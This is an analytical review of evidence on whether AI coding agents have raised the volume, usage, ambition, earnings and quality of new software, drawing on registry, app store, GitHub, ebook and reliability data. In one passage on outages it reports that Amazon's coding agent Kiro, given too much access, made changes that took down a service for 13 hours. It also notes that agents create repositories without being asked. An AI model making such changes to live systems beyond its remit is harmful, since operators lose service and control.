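The units are log points a year, which are close to percentage points when small. An upward bend of 100 log points multiplies a series' yearly growth factor by 2.7. The net column, which adds the two bends together, shows that Python in the agent period had only returned to its growth rate before ChatGPT, and the count was still well below its old path. At 26 per cent a year from December 2022, new Python packages would have reached about 2.4 times their starting level by September 2026. At the growth rates that Malo and colleagues report, they reached about 1.4 times, 40 per cent lower. Few registries keep growing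 at 26 per cent a year indefinitely, so the old path is a demanding comparison.

Answer.AI had therefore picked the registry with the weakest response of the four. Rust's growth may inflate the total, because agents let people write in languages they do not know well, and a developer who moves from Python to Rust adds to Rust's count while reducing Python's. But growth sped up in all four registries at around the same time, which suggests that switching is not the main cause.

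### GitHub

The largest totals come from GitHub. Demirer and colleagues plotted merged pull requests and new repositories on public GitHub from 2019. Both grew in a nearly straight line until the end of 2024, then began growing faster in early 2025. Pull requests rose further above their old trend than repositories did, as the researchers would expect if gains shrink between writing code and finishing projects.

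GitHub counted an average of 43.2 million merged pull requests a month, including private work, in its reporting year from September 2024 to August 2025. This was an increase of 23 per cent, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*. Commits rose by 25 per cent, to nearly a billion. These figures cover only the first months of agent use.

Malo and colleagues found that code pushes, in which a developer uploads one or more commits, were 80 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growing by an average of 15 per cent a year. Pushes grew in 99 per cent of the 184 economies in the data.

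Growth in the number of accounts explains some of this. GitHub gained 13.7 million accounts in that quarter, compared with an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024. But it had about 180 million accounts in 2025, so even four quarters at the new pace would add only about 30 per cent, while pushes grew by 80 per cent. Activity per account therefore also rose, whether from people or from agents working for them.

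GitHub's totals are the easiest to inflate. One command creates a repository, and an agent can create one without being asked. Agents also open many of GitHub's pull requests, and people may never look at some of them. The totals show that far more code is being written, which is consistent with the plateau claim.

"Show HN" posts are a little closer to finished work, because someone has decided the project is worth showing to strangers. In Malo and colleagues' series, they rose from 823 a month in early 2022 to an average of 3,846 a month over the year to September 2026. Their share of all Hacker News stories rose from 3.3 to 12.9 per cent, so the increase was not only due to the forum getting busier.

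### Demand for AI apps, spam and store rules

Agents did not necessarily cause a rise in new apps after they arrived. Developers may have been responding to consumer demand for AI apps, as they once did for torch apps and games. Obelisk Club's *App Store 2026 in numbers* (2026) found that 9.8 per cent of the 178,637 apps that had appeared in Apple's top charts since October 2026 mentioned AI in their name or the start of their description. The share was 43 per cent in graphics and design.

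If AI apps accounted for the whole rise on iOS since 2024, they would have to make up about two-thirds of the new apps in spring 2026. Apps that reach the charts are not typical of new ones, so the true share among new apps could be well above 10 per cent, but it would have to be more than six times that figure for demand alone to explain the rise. Appfigures also found that utilities had moved up the ranking of categories by new releases and that productivity apps had entered the top five. A person with an agent might build small tools of that sort for themselves and then publish them. For Python packages, by contrast, the demand explanation fits well.

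Spam is harder to dismiss. TechSpot describes clones of established apps and apps that do not work as advertised, but the MacStories writer, who expected most of the new apps to be junk, found that the quality of those pitched to the site had hardly changed. Both accounts could be correct, since developers who write to reviewers are probably more serious than average. Clones still count towards the volume that Judge asked about, but they matter much more for the separate question of use. *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) notes that downloads from the App Store grew by only 2 per cent in the half-year in which new apps doubled.

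Apple's rules have probably held the count down. Apple told The Information that a person reviews every submission, increasingly with AI's help. 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* reports that Apple had been processing more than 200,000 submissions a week and denied that reviews were taking longer, though developers complained of delays. Apple had also pulled or blocked updates to some vibe-coding apps, including Replit, because they ran code that could change the apps' purpose.

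Apple receives 200,000 submissions a week, or about 870,000 a month, and only about one in ten becomes a new app. The rest must be updates to existing apps or submissions that Apple rejected. All counts of new apps therefore leave out the extra updates from an established company that uses agents to improve its app every week instead of every month.

Figures also differ between trackers, and sometimes between reports citing the same tracker. The Information gives Sensor Tower's growth for 2025 as 30 per cent. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike*, citing the same firm's data through the investment company a16z, gives 24 per cent, with a jump of 60 per cent in December. The gap matters for 2025, when the whole effect was about as large as the gap, but very little for 2026.

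### Does the timing fit?

Coding agents were spreading quickly when iOS releases took off. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (January 2026) estimated that 15 to 19 per cent of GitHub projects showed traces of agents by mid-October 2025. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that, in the projects it examined, commits credited to AI rose from 1.6 per cent of activity in December 2025 to 6.7 per cent in March 2026, excluding ordinary bots. The number of new iOS apps a month rose by half over roughly the same period. Many practitioners also say agents became reliable that winter.

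Agents explain the earlier turning points less well. GitHub's totals began to rise faster at the start of 2025, when agents had barely launched, and Chrome extensions had begun to climb even earlier. Credit lines miss a lot of AI use, because developers can remove them or commit the work under their own names, so 1.6 per cent in December 2025 is a minimum. Even so, agents cannot have been writing much of GitHub's code nine months earlier. Better chat assistants inside the editor and the growth in accounts are likelier causes of the first part of GitHub's rise.

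Malo and colleagues tested whether their result depended on the break date by moving it up to six months either side of February 2025. Package growth still accelerated, but the best-fitting date differed between registries, and they do not claim that agents caused the change. Another possible explanation is that laid-off programmers had time to build apps, but the number of software developer jobs was at a record. New iOS apps, Ruby packages and "Show HN" posts also all surged within the same eighteen months, and it would be a strange coincidence if the reasons were unrelated. AI tools are very probably the main cause of the 2026 increase, though nobody has measured their share of it.

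### Where the plateau claim holds

The claim that the volume of new software had barely grown was right for the years most of its supporters examined. The number of new iOS apps rose by only about 10 per cent in total from 2022 to 2024, and the number of new Python packages hardly grew between ChatGPT's release and January 2025. Chrome extensions are the main exception before 2025.

New iOS apps have increased since the end of 2025, Rust, Ruby and PHP packages increased during 2025, and GitHub activity has increased since early 2025. Google Play has grown since January 2025 but is still no higher than in 2021. SourceForge showed no increase over the period.

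The claim also holds through the end of 2025 for the release rate of the most popular Python packages, one series that counts improvements to existing software. Nearly all of the growth is in new projects, many of them small and some made by people who had never published a program.

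## Whether the new software is used, more ambitious or more profitable

The number of new iOS apps doubled in the first half of 2026, while App Store downloads barely grew. TechSpot reports a similar gap for 2025, when downloads rose by 3 per cent and new apps by 30 per cent. Either the extra apps found few users, or people downloaded them instead of other apps.

### Use in the first three months

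Demirer and colleagues grouped apps by the month they first appeared and added up each group's use over its first three months. They measured use by installs on Google Play and the Chrome store, and by ratings on iOS, where they could not see installs. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, many of which come preinstalled. They also extend the result to SourceForge in their introduction, though they had no usage figures for that site.

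| Store | Total early use of new apps | Test for "almost no audience" | Share of new apps failing to find an audience during 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS | Roughly flat from 2024 to 2025 | Under 10 ratings | Rose from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | Roughly flat from 2024 to 2025 | Under 100 downloads | Rose by a smaller amount |
| Chrome | Falling, as it was before agents | Under 10 downloads | Rose from 18% to 31% |

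New apps could benefit the public if a few became hits or if many each served a small niche. People could also switch to apps that match their needs better, which would leave total use unchanged. Demirer and colleagues argue that the flat totals rule out hits and niches. They think the growing share of apps with almost no audience rules out better matching too, because an app that people were switching to would collect at least ten ratings. In their introduction they say only that the evidence does not strongly support better matching, and that wording fits the data better.

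The evidence against new hit apps is good for the months it covers, since a very popular app normally gathers ratings within weeks. But an app needs three months of data to be counted, and the records end in April 2026, so the last complete group of apps was released around January. The monthly number of new iOS apps rose by more than a third after that. Products also tend to need several rounds of feedback before they catch on, and Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they have barely a year of data from after agents arrived.

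Download totals are a poor way to detect niche apps. Google Play was adding about 18,000 more apps a month in spring 2026 than in January 2025. If each drew 500 downloads, they would add 9 million to a monthly total in the hundreds of millions, too small a change to distinguish from normal variation. Measured by downloads, the added value would also be small. Whether downloads are the right measure depends on whether a tool that 200 people open every day is worth more than a game that 200,000 people try once.

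The test for matching uses shares, but the number of apps that found an audience matters more. On iOS, the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, so the number of such apps rose if total releases grew by more than half. Releases grew by 84 per cent between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. If the share was still 14 per cent in early 2026, about 11,000 new apps a month were reaching ten ratings, up from 9,000 a year earlier. On Chrome, releases needed to grow by only 19 per cent for more extensions to reach ten downloads, and they probably grew by more than that. Ten ratings is also a lot for a small app, because few users rate anything.

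People have little spare time for new apps, however good they are. According to *Sensor Tower: The State of the Mobile Market in 2026*, from gamedevreports, the average user spent 3.6 hours a day in apps in 2025, up 1.1 per cent, and total downloads rose by 0.8 per cent to 149 billion. When total hours barely grow, time spent on a new app mostly comes out of time spent on others, so total use stays flat whether the new apps are bad or excellent. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot tell whether poor apps or crowded search results explain the flat use. Their data support the claim that use plateaued, since people were using no more new software at the end of 2025 than in 2024, but they are weaker evidence that the new apps benefited nobody.

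### What happened to books

Amazon's ebook store had a similar surge in new titles earlier, and economists can estimate which of those titles contain AI-written text. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, sampled more than 330,000 titles to represent the 10 million ebooks released on Amazon from 2020 to 2025. They measured each book's use mainly by the number of ratings it had by April 2026. Monthly releases roughly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, while average ratings fell.

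Reimers and Waldfogel then ran an AI detector over more than 50,000 of the titles. The share of new books with AI text rose from about zero in 2022 to 30 per cent in 2023, and passed 60 per cent during 2025. These books had fewer ratings, worse sales ranks and lower star scores than the rest. Comparing books by the same author removed nearly two-thirds of the gap, because authors whose earlier books had sold poorly were more likely to use AI. The gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025, and the number of human-written books did not fall.

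To put a value on the extra titles, the two economists used a standard model of consumer choice. In its simplest form, the benefit that readers get from a set of books is proportional to

ln(1 + Σ e^δ),

where δ measures how attractive each book is and the sum runs over all the books on sale. Suppose there are 1,000 books and each adds 0.001 to the sum. The sum is 1 and the benefit is ln 2, or 0.693. Now add 2,000 AI books, each contributing a twentieth as much as an old one. The sum rises to 1.1 and the benefit to ln 2.1, or 0.742. Readers have three times as many books to choose from and are 7 per cent better off.

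Using their own calibration, which also allows for some books being closer substitutes than others, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that readers' gain from AI books was under 1 per cent in 2023, over 3 per cent in 2024 and about 7 per cent in 2025. The gain comes mostly from moderately popular titles. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of an earlier version of their paper, reports that the 200th-best new book in a category had improved but the top 100 had not. It also estimates that the lower average quality of new books would have left readers 13 per cent worse off if the number of releases had not risen, but the extra releases turned that into a gain of about 5 per cent.

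The size of the gain is uncertain. In January 2026 Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise readers' benefit by a quarter to a half. In May they put the gain for 2025 at 7 per cent, and a later revision, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes it as only modest. The May figure is lower partly because it counts only books in which the detector found AI text. The formula also leans towards finding a gain, because every extra book adds to the total and nothing is subtracted for the time readers spend sorting through bad ones.

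*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), a second and more pessimistic study, covers 14,419 self-published works of genre fiction, such as romance and fantasy, released between January 2023 and March 2026. According to Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing*, the study's main finding is that the cumulative catalogue grew 38-fold while quarterly sales grew sevenfold. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a catalogue that starts from nothing in January 2023 grows 39-fold between its first month and its 39th even if authors publish at a constant rate.

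Books in which AI wrote over a quarter of the text made up 20 per cent of titles but 12 per cent of copies sold, so on average they sold a little over half as many copies as other books. A few sold very well, including one that sold more than 80,000 copies in a year. The study also found that books without AI text fell in the sales rankings, most of all in genres where AI had spread furthest. Authors may therefore be losing income, even though Reimers and Waldfogel found that those who were already publishing have not written less.

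The evidence from books doesn't settle the question for apps. Variety is worth a lot to romance readers, who want another novel when they finish one, but someone with a good note-taking app doesn't need more of them. Many of the books also had years to collect ratings, while the apps had three months. Still, the books show that consumers can benefit slightly overall even when average quality falls and most new titles fail.

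### Ambition

Usage is a poor measure of whether people are attempting bigger or harder things. Researchers could instead look at the difficulty of each task, the range of languages and libraries a developer uses, the scale of the products people set out to build, or how much they do that used to go undone. Chen and Stratton found no sign that engineers at firms with agents were taking on harder issues, but Anthropic's staff said that about a quarter of their work with Claude would not otherwise have been done.

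In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 developers on GitHub for 28 months and identified the programming language of each of the 57 million files the developers changed. They dated each developer's adoption of Claude Code by the first commit that credited Claude, and compared early adopters with later ones. The number of languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5 in the month of adoption, from an average of 0.9. The number of languages they had never used before rose by 1.2, about four times the usual rate. Specialists took up two to three times as many new languages as generalists who had been equally active.

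An average of 0.9 means that many developers wrote no code in some months, whereas the month of adoption contains at least one commit by definition. Quispe and Xu checked whether this explained the increase by leaving out the language of that first commit, and the increase survived. They also removed every commit that credited Claude, and about two-thirds of the increase remained. They take this as proof that they were not simply counting the agent's output, but the remaining increase may come from new projects that led developers to install Claude, not from Claude itself. Some of it may also be Claude's uncredited work. Quispe and Xu concede that a person who decides to write an app in Rust may install Claude Code for that reason, and they call their results associations.

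A wider range of languages also does not mean that developers learned them, since the measure reflects what they can deliver by directing an agent and checking its work. Nor does it show that their projects became more ambitious in the ordinary sense, because a 30-line script in an unfamiliar language counts as much as a new database.

To study what people set out to build, Malo and colleagues counted GitHub projects that describe themselves as an "open source alternative", usually to a commercial product. There were 3.3 of them per 100,000 new repositories in 2022 and 11.9 in the year to autumn 2026. Among projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks), the rate rose from 91 to 290 per 100,000. On Hacker News, however, the share of "Show HN" posts offering an alternative to something fell slightly, from 1.50 to 1.25 per cent. The new projects may also be fragile. In a small sample,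 alternatives from the agent period had a median of four contributors, against 167 for those that predate ChatGPT, though the older projects have had longer to recruit.

The Craft suite is a striking example of more ambitious software. Between 30 September and 7 October 2026, its creators opened repositories for 12 applications meant to replace Photoshop, Premiere Pro, Word, Excel, AutoCAD and other large commercial products. After 12 days of public work, the suite had 2.6 million lines of code and 11,760 commits, at least 61 per cent of which credited an AI. Each application included instructions for agents to work on their own and ask a human only about licensing, publishing or secrets.

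The project's results are less impressive. Its own plans list nine of the applications as alpha and three as pre-alpha, with a median readiness for real work of 50 per cent. Journalists complained of missing features and heavy memory use. Release files were downloaded 4.1 million times, but that figure includes automatic updates. The suite was not the work of a lone programmer, since 876 outsiders submitted pull requests. The project shows that a huge volume of code can now be produced in under two weeks, but the software may be about half finished at that point.

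Many newcomers make much less ambitious software. *Is the era of mobile AI slop games here*, an analysis by the games consultancy Naavik, found that the recent growth in mobile games came mostly from simple ones, with board and puzzle games growing fastest on iOS and arcade and casual games on Android. Kuscu, whom DW (2026) interviewed about AI-assisted mobile games, expects developers to keep moving towards smaller games that are quicker to make, and doubts that "every viral success story will be repeated".

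### Earnings from mobile games

Naavik's article also has the most direct evidence on whether extra releases make money. It uses Sensor Tower's data to compare games released from December 2025 to February 2026 with those from the preceding period. Releases rose by 77 per cent, but the number of games that earned more than 20,000 dollars in March 2026, Naavik's definition of success, rose by 14 per cent.

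The success rate therefore fell by about 36 per cent. If the original number of games would have produced as many successes as before, each additional game was only about a fifth as likely to succeed as the original ones. Naavik describes the ratio of successes as not significantly changed, which is true in the sense that nearly all games failed in both periods. Of the 190,000 mobile games released in 2025, about 1.3 per cent had more than 500,000 downloads in their first year, according to PocketGamer.biz (2026).

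The comparison is flawed because the newer games were at most about four months old in March, while the older ones had been out for longer. Some games earn most at launch, which would make the newer group look better. Others depend on a few heavy spenders who start spending late. The advertising company Moloco analysed 55 game launches and found, according to PocketGamer.biz, that only 13 per cent of the eventual big spenders in games of this kind made their first purchase in the launch month. Games released in February might therefore still catch up. Naavik also counted the iOS and Android versions of a game separately, and Sensor Tower attributed the jump in releases partly to holiday demand.

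Even so, more games succeeded. If the 14 per cent figure is right, some developers are earning money from games they would not otherwise have made. The average return on a new game fell, but total returns may have risen a little.

### Spending and profits

Sensor Tower's estimates of spending in Apple's and Google's app stores allow a longer comparison. Annual and quarterly totals come from Sensor Tower's *Boosted by Gen-AI Services, Consumers Spent More Money in Apps than Games* (2026), Mobile Marketing Reads' *Global IAP revenue hits $43.5B in Q1 2026* and PocketGamer.biz's *Global mobile IAP revenue reached $43.6bn, up 5.3% year-on-year* (2026). Dubach's *Where mobile money goes now* separates games from other apps, and 9to5Mac's *Non-gaming apps drove mobile spending growth in Q2 as games fell 4.5%* (2026) has the most recent figure for games. Staff and AI costs come from Malo and colleagues.

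| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in apps other than games | About $30 billion (2020) | $85.6 billion (2025) |
| Spending in mobile games | Peaked in 2021 | $81.8 billion (2025); down 4.5% on the year in April to June 2026 |
| Spending in all apps | $81.1 billion (January to June 2025) | $87.1 billion (January to June 2026) |
| Staff at US software publishers | 664,300 (peak, November 2022) | 652,900 (August 2026) |
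| Cheapest AI run to solve 60% of one coding benchmark | $186.50 (December 2024) | $4.80 (August 2025) |

Spending on apps has risen a great deal since the start of the decade, so the plateau claim is wrong if it means the app business has stopped growing. But AI coding tools do not appear to be the reason. Spending rose by about 7 per cent in the half-year in which new iOS apps doubled, slower than the 10.6 per cent growth of 2025. Much of the growth also comes from selling AI to consumers, as ChatGPT does, which is different from using AI to write software. Dubach reports that generative AI apps added 3.5 billion dollars in 2025, more than a fifth of the increase. Apple (2026), citing a study it published itself, likewise reports four times more growth in billings among apps with AI features for consumers.

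If thousands of small developers were earning well from new apps, income outside the biggest titles should be growing. In 2025 the top 1 per cent of apps took 92.2 per cent of spending, leaving 13.1 billion dollars for the other 99 per cent. The share going to that 99 per cent had not grown for four years among non-game apps, according to gamedevreports, but had risen to 7.5 per cent among games. The data end before the surge of 2026.

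Some of the weakness in games comes from how sales are measured. Bain's *Gaming Report* (2026) cites an estimate that players spent about 17 billion dollars directly with mobile publishers in a year, roughly 15 per cent of the market. The app stores do not record those sales. At two large publishers, Modern Times Group and Playtika, direct sales rose from about 25 to 40 per cent of revenue in a year. A shift like that could account for the whole 4.5 per cent fall.

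The usual measures of a software company's performance are revenue per employee and profit margin. US software publishers had slightly fewer staff in August 2026 than in late 2022, so any sales growth since then raised their revenue per employee. That is weak evidence about AI, because firms can also raise revenue per employee by increasing prices or cutting staff hired during the pandemic. Profit margins are also hard to interpret, because if every firm in a market can write code more cheaply, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

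The cost of AI must also be subtracted from the productivity gain. In 2021 this cost was practically nothing, because GitHub only started selling Copilot in 2022. The benchmark result in the table became 39 times cheaper in eight months, but developers have responded by using larger models for much more work. Gergely used list prices to value 30 days of usage at Meta at $900 million, which is about $10,600 for each of the 85,000 workers on the leaderboard.

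Suppose a developer costs an employer 200,000 dollars a year and finishes 8 per cent more work with agents, a gain that is consistent with Chen and Stratton's firm records but not established by them. If the extra work is worth what the employer already pays for work, it is worth 16,000 dollars a year, or about 1,300 a month. To cover an agent bill of 10,600 dollars a month, the developer would have to finish about 64 per cent more work. Heavy use of agents can therefore lower a firm's profits even when it makes every developer faster. Software firms that build AI into their products also pay for the computing power that each customer request uses, whereas a copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply.

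### Software that customers build for themselves

A company that writes its own expense tracker adds nothing to any app store, and it may take revenue away from a firm that sells one. Malo and colleagues set out when this makes sense. A company that buys software pays for the subscription, connecting it to other systems, and administration, and risks becoming locked in. A company that builds its own pays for making and checking the tool, switching to it, hosting, and maintenance, and bears the expected cost of failures. Agents make the first version much cheaper, but they may reduce the other costs of building less.

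A team of 20 that pays 15 dollars per person each month for a screen recorder spends 10,800 dollars over three years. Suppose someone can build a replacement with an agent for 1,500 dollars' worth of time, and hosting costs 50 dollars a month, or 1,800 dollars over the same period. If maintenance takes an hour a month at 75 dollars an hour, the replacement costs 6,000 dollars in total, which is less than the subscription. If maintenance takes four hours a month, the total rises to 14,100 dollars and the subscription is cheaper.

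Recent models can produce the first version of an application. Nine of them scored between 86 and 92 per cent on Vibe Code Bench, which tests whether the features work in web applications that models build from short specifications. The benchmark sets up the working environment for the models and does not test security or maintenance.

Two surveys that Malo and colleagues cite indicate how often customers build their own software instead of buying it. McKinsey, a consulting firm, collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Of the respondents, 32 per cent said their organisation had skipped buying at least one program or feature because coding agents let its own staff make what it needed. The figure does not show how much money was involved, because a firm that skipped one purchase counts the same as a firm that skipped fifty. McKinsey also did not check whether the home-made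 tools worked or were still in use.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked developers who build software inside their organisations what it was for. Of the 13,338 who answered, 77.3 per cent wrote small scripts and 63.0 per cent made internal tools for their team. Only 18.6 per cent said they were replacing paid vendors. Most internal software therefore seems to fill gaps that no product filled before. If so, it adds to the world's software but is missing from store counts. Developers wrote such scripts long before AI, though, and the survey does not show how many are new.

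Company accounts of building tools in-house are rare and come from interested parties. Lucid, a software company, said its product team compared commercial tools for researching customer accounts and then built its own, called Archie, around Lucid's data. It reported that the project also involved usage charges, code review and security work, and that it was unclear who would maintain the tool.

Sales of commercial software have not suffered, which suggests that customers are not abandoning vendors on a large scale. Purchased packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 per cent of US software investment between 2022 and 2025, while software that firms write for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 per cent. National accounts value in-house software by what developers are paid, so they would not show the extra output of a team that builds twice as much on the same salaries.

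Vendors also lead in installs through Homebrew, a tool for installing programs on Macs. Yearly installs of Postman, a commercial tool for testing connections between programs, more than doubled between 2019 and 2026, and those of the workplace app Notion grew tenfold. AppFlowy, a free alternative to Notion, reached only 2.4 per cent of Notion's installs. Bruno, a free alternative to Postman, reached 54 per cent of Postman's, but Bruno was started before ChatGPT existed.

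Freelancers may feel the change sooner than software vendors, because a small job is easier to hand to an agent than a whole product. In its latest reported quarter, the freelance marketplace Fiverr had 21.9 per cent fewer active buyers than a year earlier, which its management partly blamed on AI. Its rival Upwork lost 4.1 per cent of its clients, but its adjusted operating profit rose by 12.3 per cent. Both sites also sell many services other than programming. Malo and colleagues propose repeating the developer survey by 2028 to see whether the share replacing paid vendors has risen above 18.6 per cent. They point out that an increase in repositories alone would not show that anyone had stopped paying vendors.

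## Software quality: faults, outages, maintenance and security

Downloads and sales are poor guides to software quality, because a program with millions of users can still crash every week. No other single number is enough either. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, note that researchers have measured quality by fault density, rigour of specification, user satisfaction and technical debt, which is the extra work that today's shortcuts cause later. These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a team that writes more tests will record more faults but release software with fewer of them.

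| Aspect | Usual measure | What else moves the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | Bugs logged, or the share of automated checks that pass | How hard people look, and how strict the checks are |
| Outages | Incidents, or the share of changes that need urgent repair | The number of changes, traffic, failures at suppliers |
| Maintenance | Complexity scores and warnings from code scanners | The size of the program |
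| Security | Published vulnerabilities | The number of people and tools searching, and the rules for recording |

Whether a study reports faults as a rate or a total matters as much as which measure it uses. A team that merges 100 changes a month, five of them faulty, has a fault rate of 5 per cent. If AI doubles its output and eight changes are faulty, the rate an engineer would use to judge the tool falls to 4 per cent, but customers would notice 60 per cent more faults.

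### Faults

Faros AI sells software that gathers data from a company's engineering tools and shows managers the effects of AI. It has twice compared work under high and low AI use. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* and *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) contain most of the results.

| Difference with high AI use | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10,000 | 22,000 |
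| Pull requests merged | +98% | +16% |
| Size of a pull request | +154% | +51% |
| Time in review | +91% | +441% (median) |
| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |

In the 2025 figures, developers logged 9 per cent more bugs but merged 98 per cent more pull requests, so bugs per pull request fell by about 45 per cent. In 2026 Faros found that bugs per pull request had risen by 28 per cent. Faros treats the change as a worsening trend, but its sample had more than doubled, and the gain in merged pull requests had shrunk from 98 to 16 per cent even though the tools had improved. Much of the difference between the two studies may come from which teams they included and how they defined low AI use.

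Neither study can isolate AI's effect, since teams that adopt AI heavily may also be growing fast or starting new products. A lack of code review is one plausible way AI could lead to faults. Faros AI's *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026* reports that pull requests merged with no review by either a person or an agent rose by 31 per cent. The company doubts that teams chose this deliberately.

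CircleCI sells a service that runs automated checks on code changes. Its records show that the success rate on the main branch, the shared copy of the code from which a team releases, fell from the mid-80s in 2023 and 2024 to 70.8 per cent by February 2026, the lowest in over five years (CircleCI, 2026). The typical team needed 72 minutes to repair a broken main branch, 13 per cent longer than a year before (CircleCI, 2026).

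The median team runs its main-branch checks about 1.7 times a day. At a 70.8 per cent success rate and 72 minutes per repair, its shared code is broken for roughly 36 minutes a day, compared with 16 minutes at an 85 per cent success rate and 64 minutes per repair. Multiplying medians is crude, but a doubling is large enough to notice.

Autocomplete and chat were both in wide use by 2024 and the success rate held up, so the fall fits the arrival of agents better than the arrival of AI in general. The rate had recovered to 76.7 per cent in the second quarter. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports a further recovery in August and faster repairs, although teams were running more checks each time. Developers' use of agents was still growing over those months, so either teams or models had become better at avoiding some of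 the earlier breakages.

A failed check is also a fault caught before release, so a low success rate can mean bad code or good checks. CircleCI's claim that the top 5 per cent of teams had worked out how to ship more with AI has the opposite problem. A critic observed in *More code, less delivery* that those teams' automated runs averaged six seconds, which is hardly long enough to test anything.

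### Failed releases and outages

DORA surveys people in software teams every year about throughput, meaning how quickly and how often they deliver changes, and instability, meaning how often those changes go wrong and need repair. In 2024, respondents who used more AI reported lower throughput and more instability. In DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on a survey of nearly 5,000 people, AI users reported higher throughput but still more instability. DORA's explanation is that teams had adapted for speed but the systems around them had not caught up. RedMonk (2025) notes that 90 per cent of the 2025 respondents used AI at work, so DORA was mostly comparing heavy users with light ones. All respondents were also describing their own teams.

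In May 2026 DORA published a report on what firms get back from spending on AI. It describes a J-curve, in which productivity dips for one to three months before it climbs (summarised in DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026)). According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), the change failure rate in the report's model, the share of changes that cause a failure in the live product, rises from 5 to 6 per cent after a firm adopts AI. If the firm also ships 20 per cent more changes, 100 changes with five failures become 120 changes with 7.2, a 44 per cent increase in failures.

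Faros's 2026 data show a similar rise in monthly incidents, 58 per cent, but Faros gives more prominence to its finding that incidents per pull request more than tripled. The two figures are hard to reconcile. Merged pull requests rose by 16 per cent, so incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36 per cent, and they could have tripled only if the number of pull requests had nearly halved. *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash* warns that one pull request can be linked to several incidents, but that does not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that Faros averaged ratios across teams, which would give great weight to teams that merged very little. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* presents the same increase, 242 per cent, as a DORA finding, but it should not count as a second piece of evidence.

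The companies responsible for the largest outages of the period have publicly explained them. Facebook went offline for about six hours in October 2021 after a command during maintenance cut off its data centres. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In October 2025 two automated processes at Amazon's cloud division interfered with each other and erased the address of a database service that much of the internet depends on. A month later Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, changed the permissions on a database, which caused a file that its machines load to double in size and exceed a built-in limit.

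None of these companies blamed AI-written code. That is weak evidence that AI was not involved, because post-mortems usually focus on which safeguard was missing, and seldom on who or what wrote the code. However, the causes were familiar, and the first two outages happened before agents could have contributed.

An agent was involved in one smaller failure. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes that took down a cost-tracking service in part of China for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon called it user error, because an engineer had given the agent too much access. Both accounts can be true. The fault lay in what the agent did to a running system, so no review of its code would have caught it.

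Spotify has come closest to linking AI with reliability trouble in general. Its monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company then reworked its testing, its monitoring and its ability to undo bad releases. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer, who heads technology at the company, writes that four pressures tested its reliability at once. He blames the pace of change, not "AI slop". More changes can cause more trouble even if the code is as good as before. If one change in a thousand causes trouble, doubling the number of changes doubles the trouble. Singer does, however, have reasons to defend a tool his company has invested in. Teams surveyed by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, also reported pressure on reviews and worries about reliability (Pogorelec,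 *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, 2026).

### Maintenance

Maintenance is the only aspect of quality for which researchers have tried to isolate AI's effect with a comparison group. He, Miller and colleagues dated each GitHub project's adoption of Cursor by its first commit of a settings file, much as Demirer and colleagues did for Claude Code. They studied 806 projects with at least ten stars, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared these with 1,380 projects that never adopted it but had the same main language and similar activity over the previous six months. Their monthly data run from January 2024 to August 2025.

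Like Chen and Stratton, they used a staggered difference-in-differences design. Adopters and comparison projects had similar trends in the months before adoption, which supports this approach.

| Outcome | Average change after adopting Cursor | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | No |
| Lines of code added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Warnings from a code scanner | +30.3% | Yes |
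| Duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

The averages don't show how quickly the gains in output faded. In the first month, commits rose by 55 per cent and projects added three to five times as many lines as they would have otherwise. In the second month, the gain in commits was 14.5 per cent, and after that there was no reliable gain in commits or lines added. Warnings and complexity rose and stayed up. Both measures come from SonarQube, a program that scans code without running it. Its warnings flag likely faults, security holes and bad habits, and its complexity score estimates how hard the code is for a person to follow.

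He and colleagues think the extra complexity caused part of the lost speed. In a second model, which follows the measures from month to month, projects that became more complex added fewer lines in the next month. But complexity would have to rise roughly threefold, or warnings fivefold, to cancel Cursor's boost completely, and the actual rises were far smaller. They also find it highly plausible that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, got frustrated and used it less. Speed did stay up in the months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

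When the second model accounts for how much each program grew, Cursor has no detectable effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity falls to about 9 per cent. On this evidence, most of the added maintenance burden comes from having more code, and a smaller part comes from code that is more complex than a person would have written.

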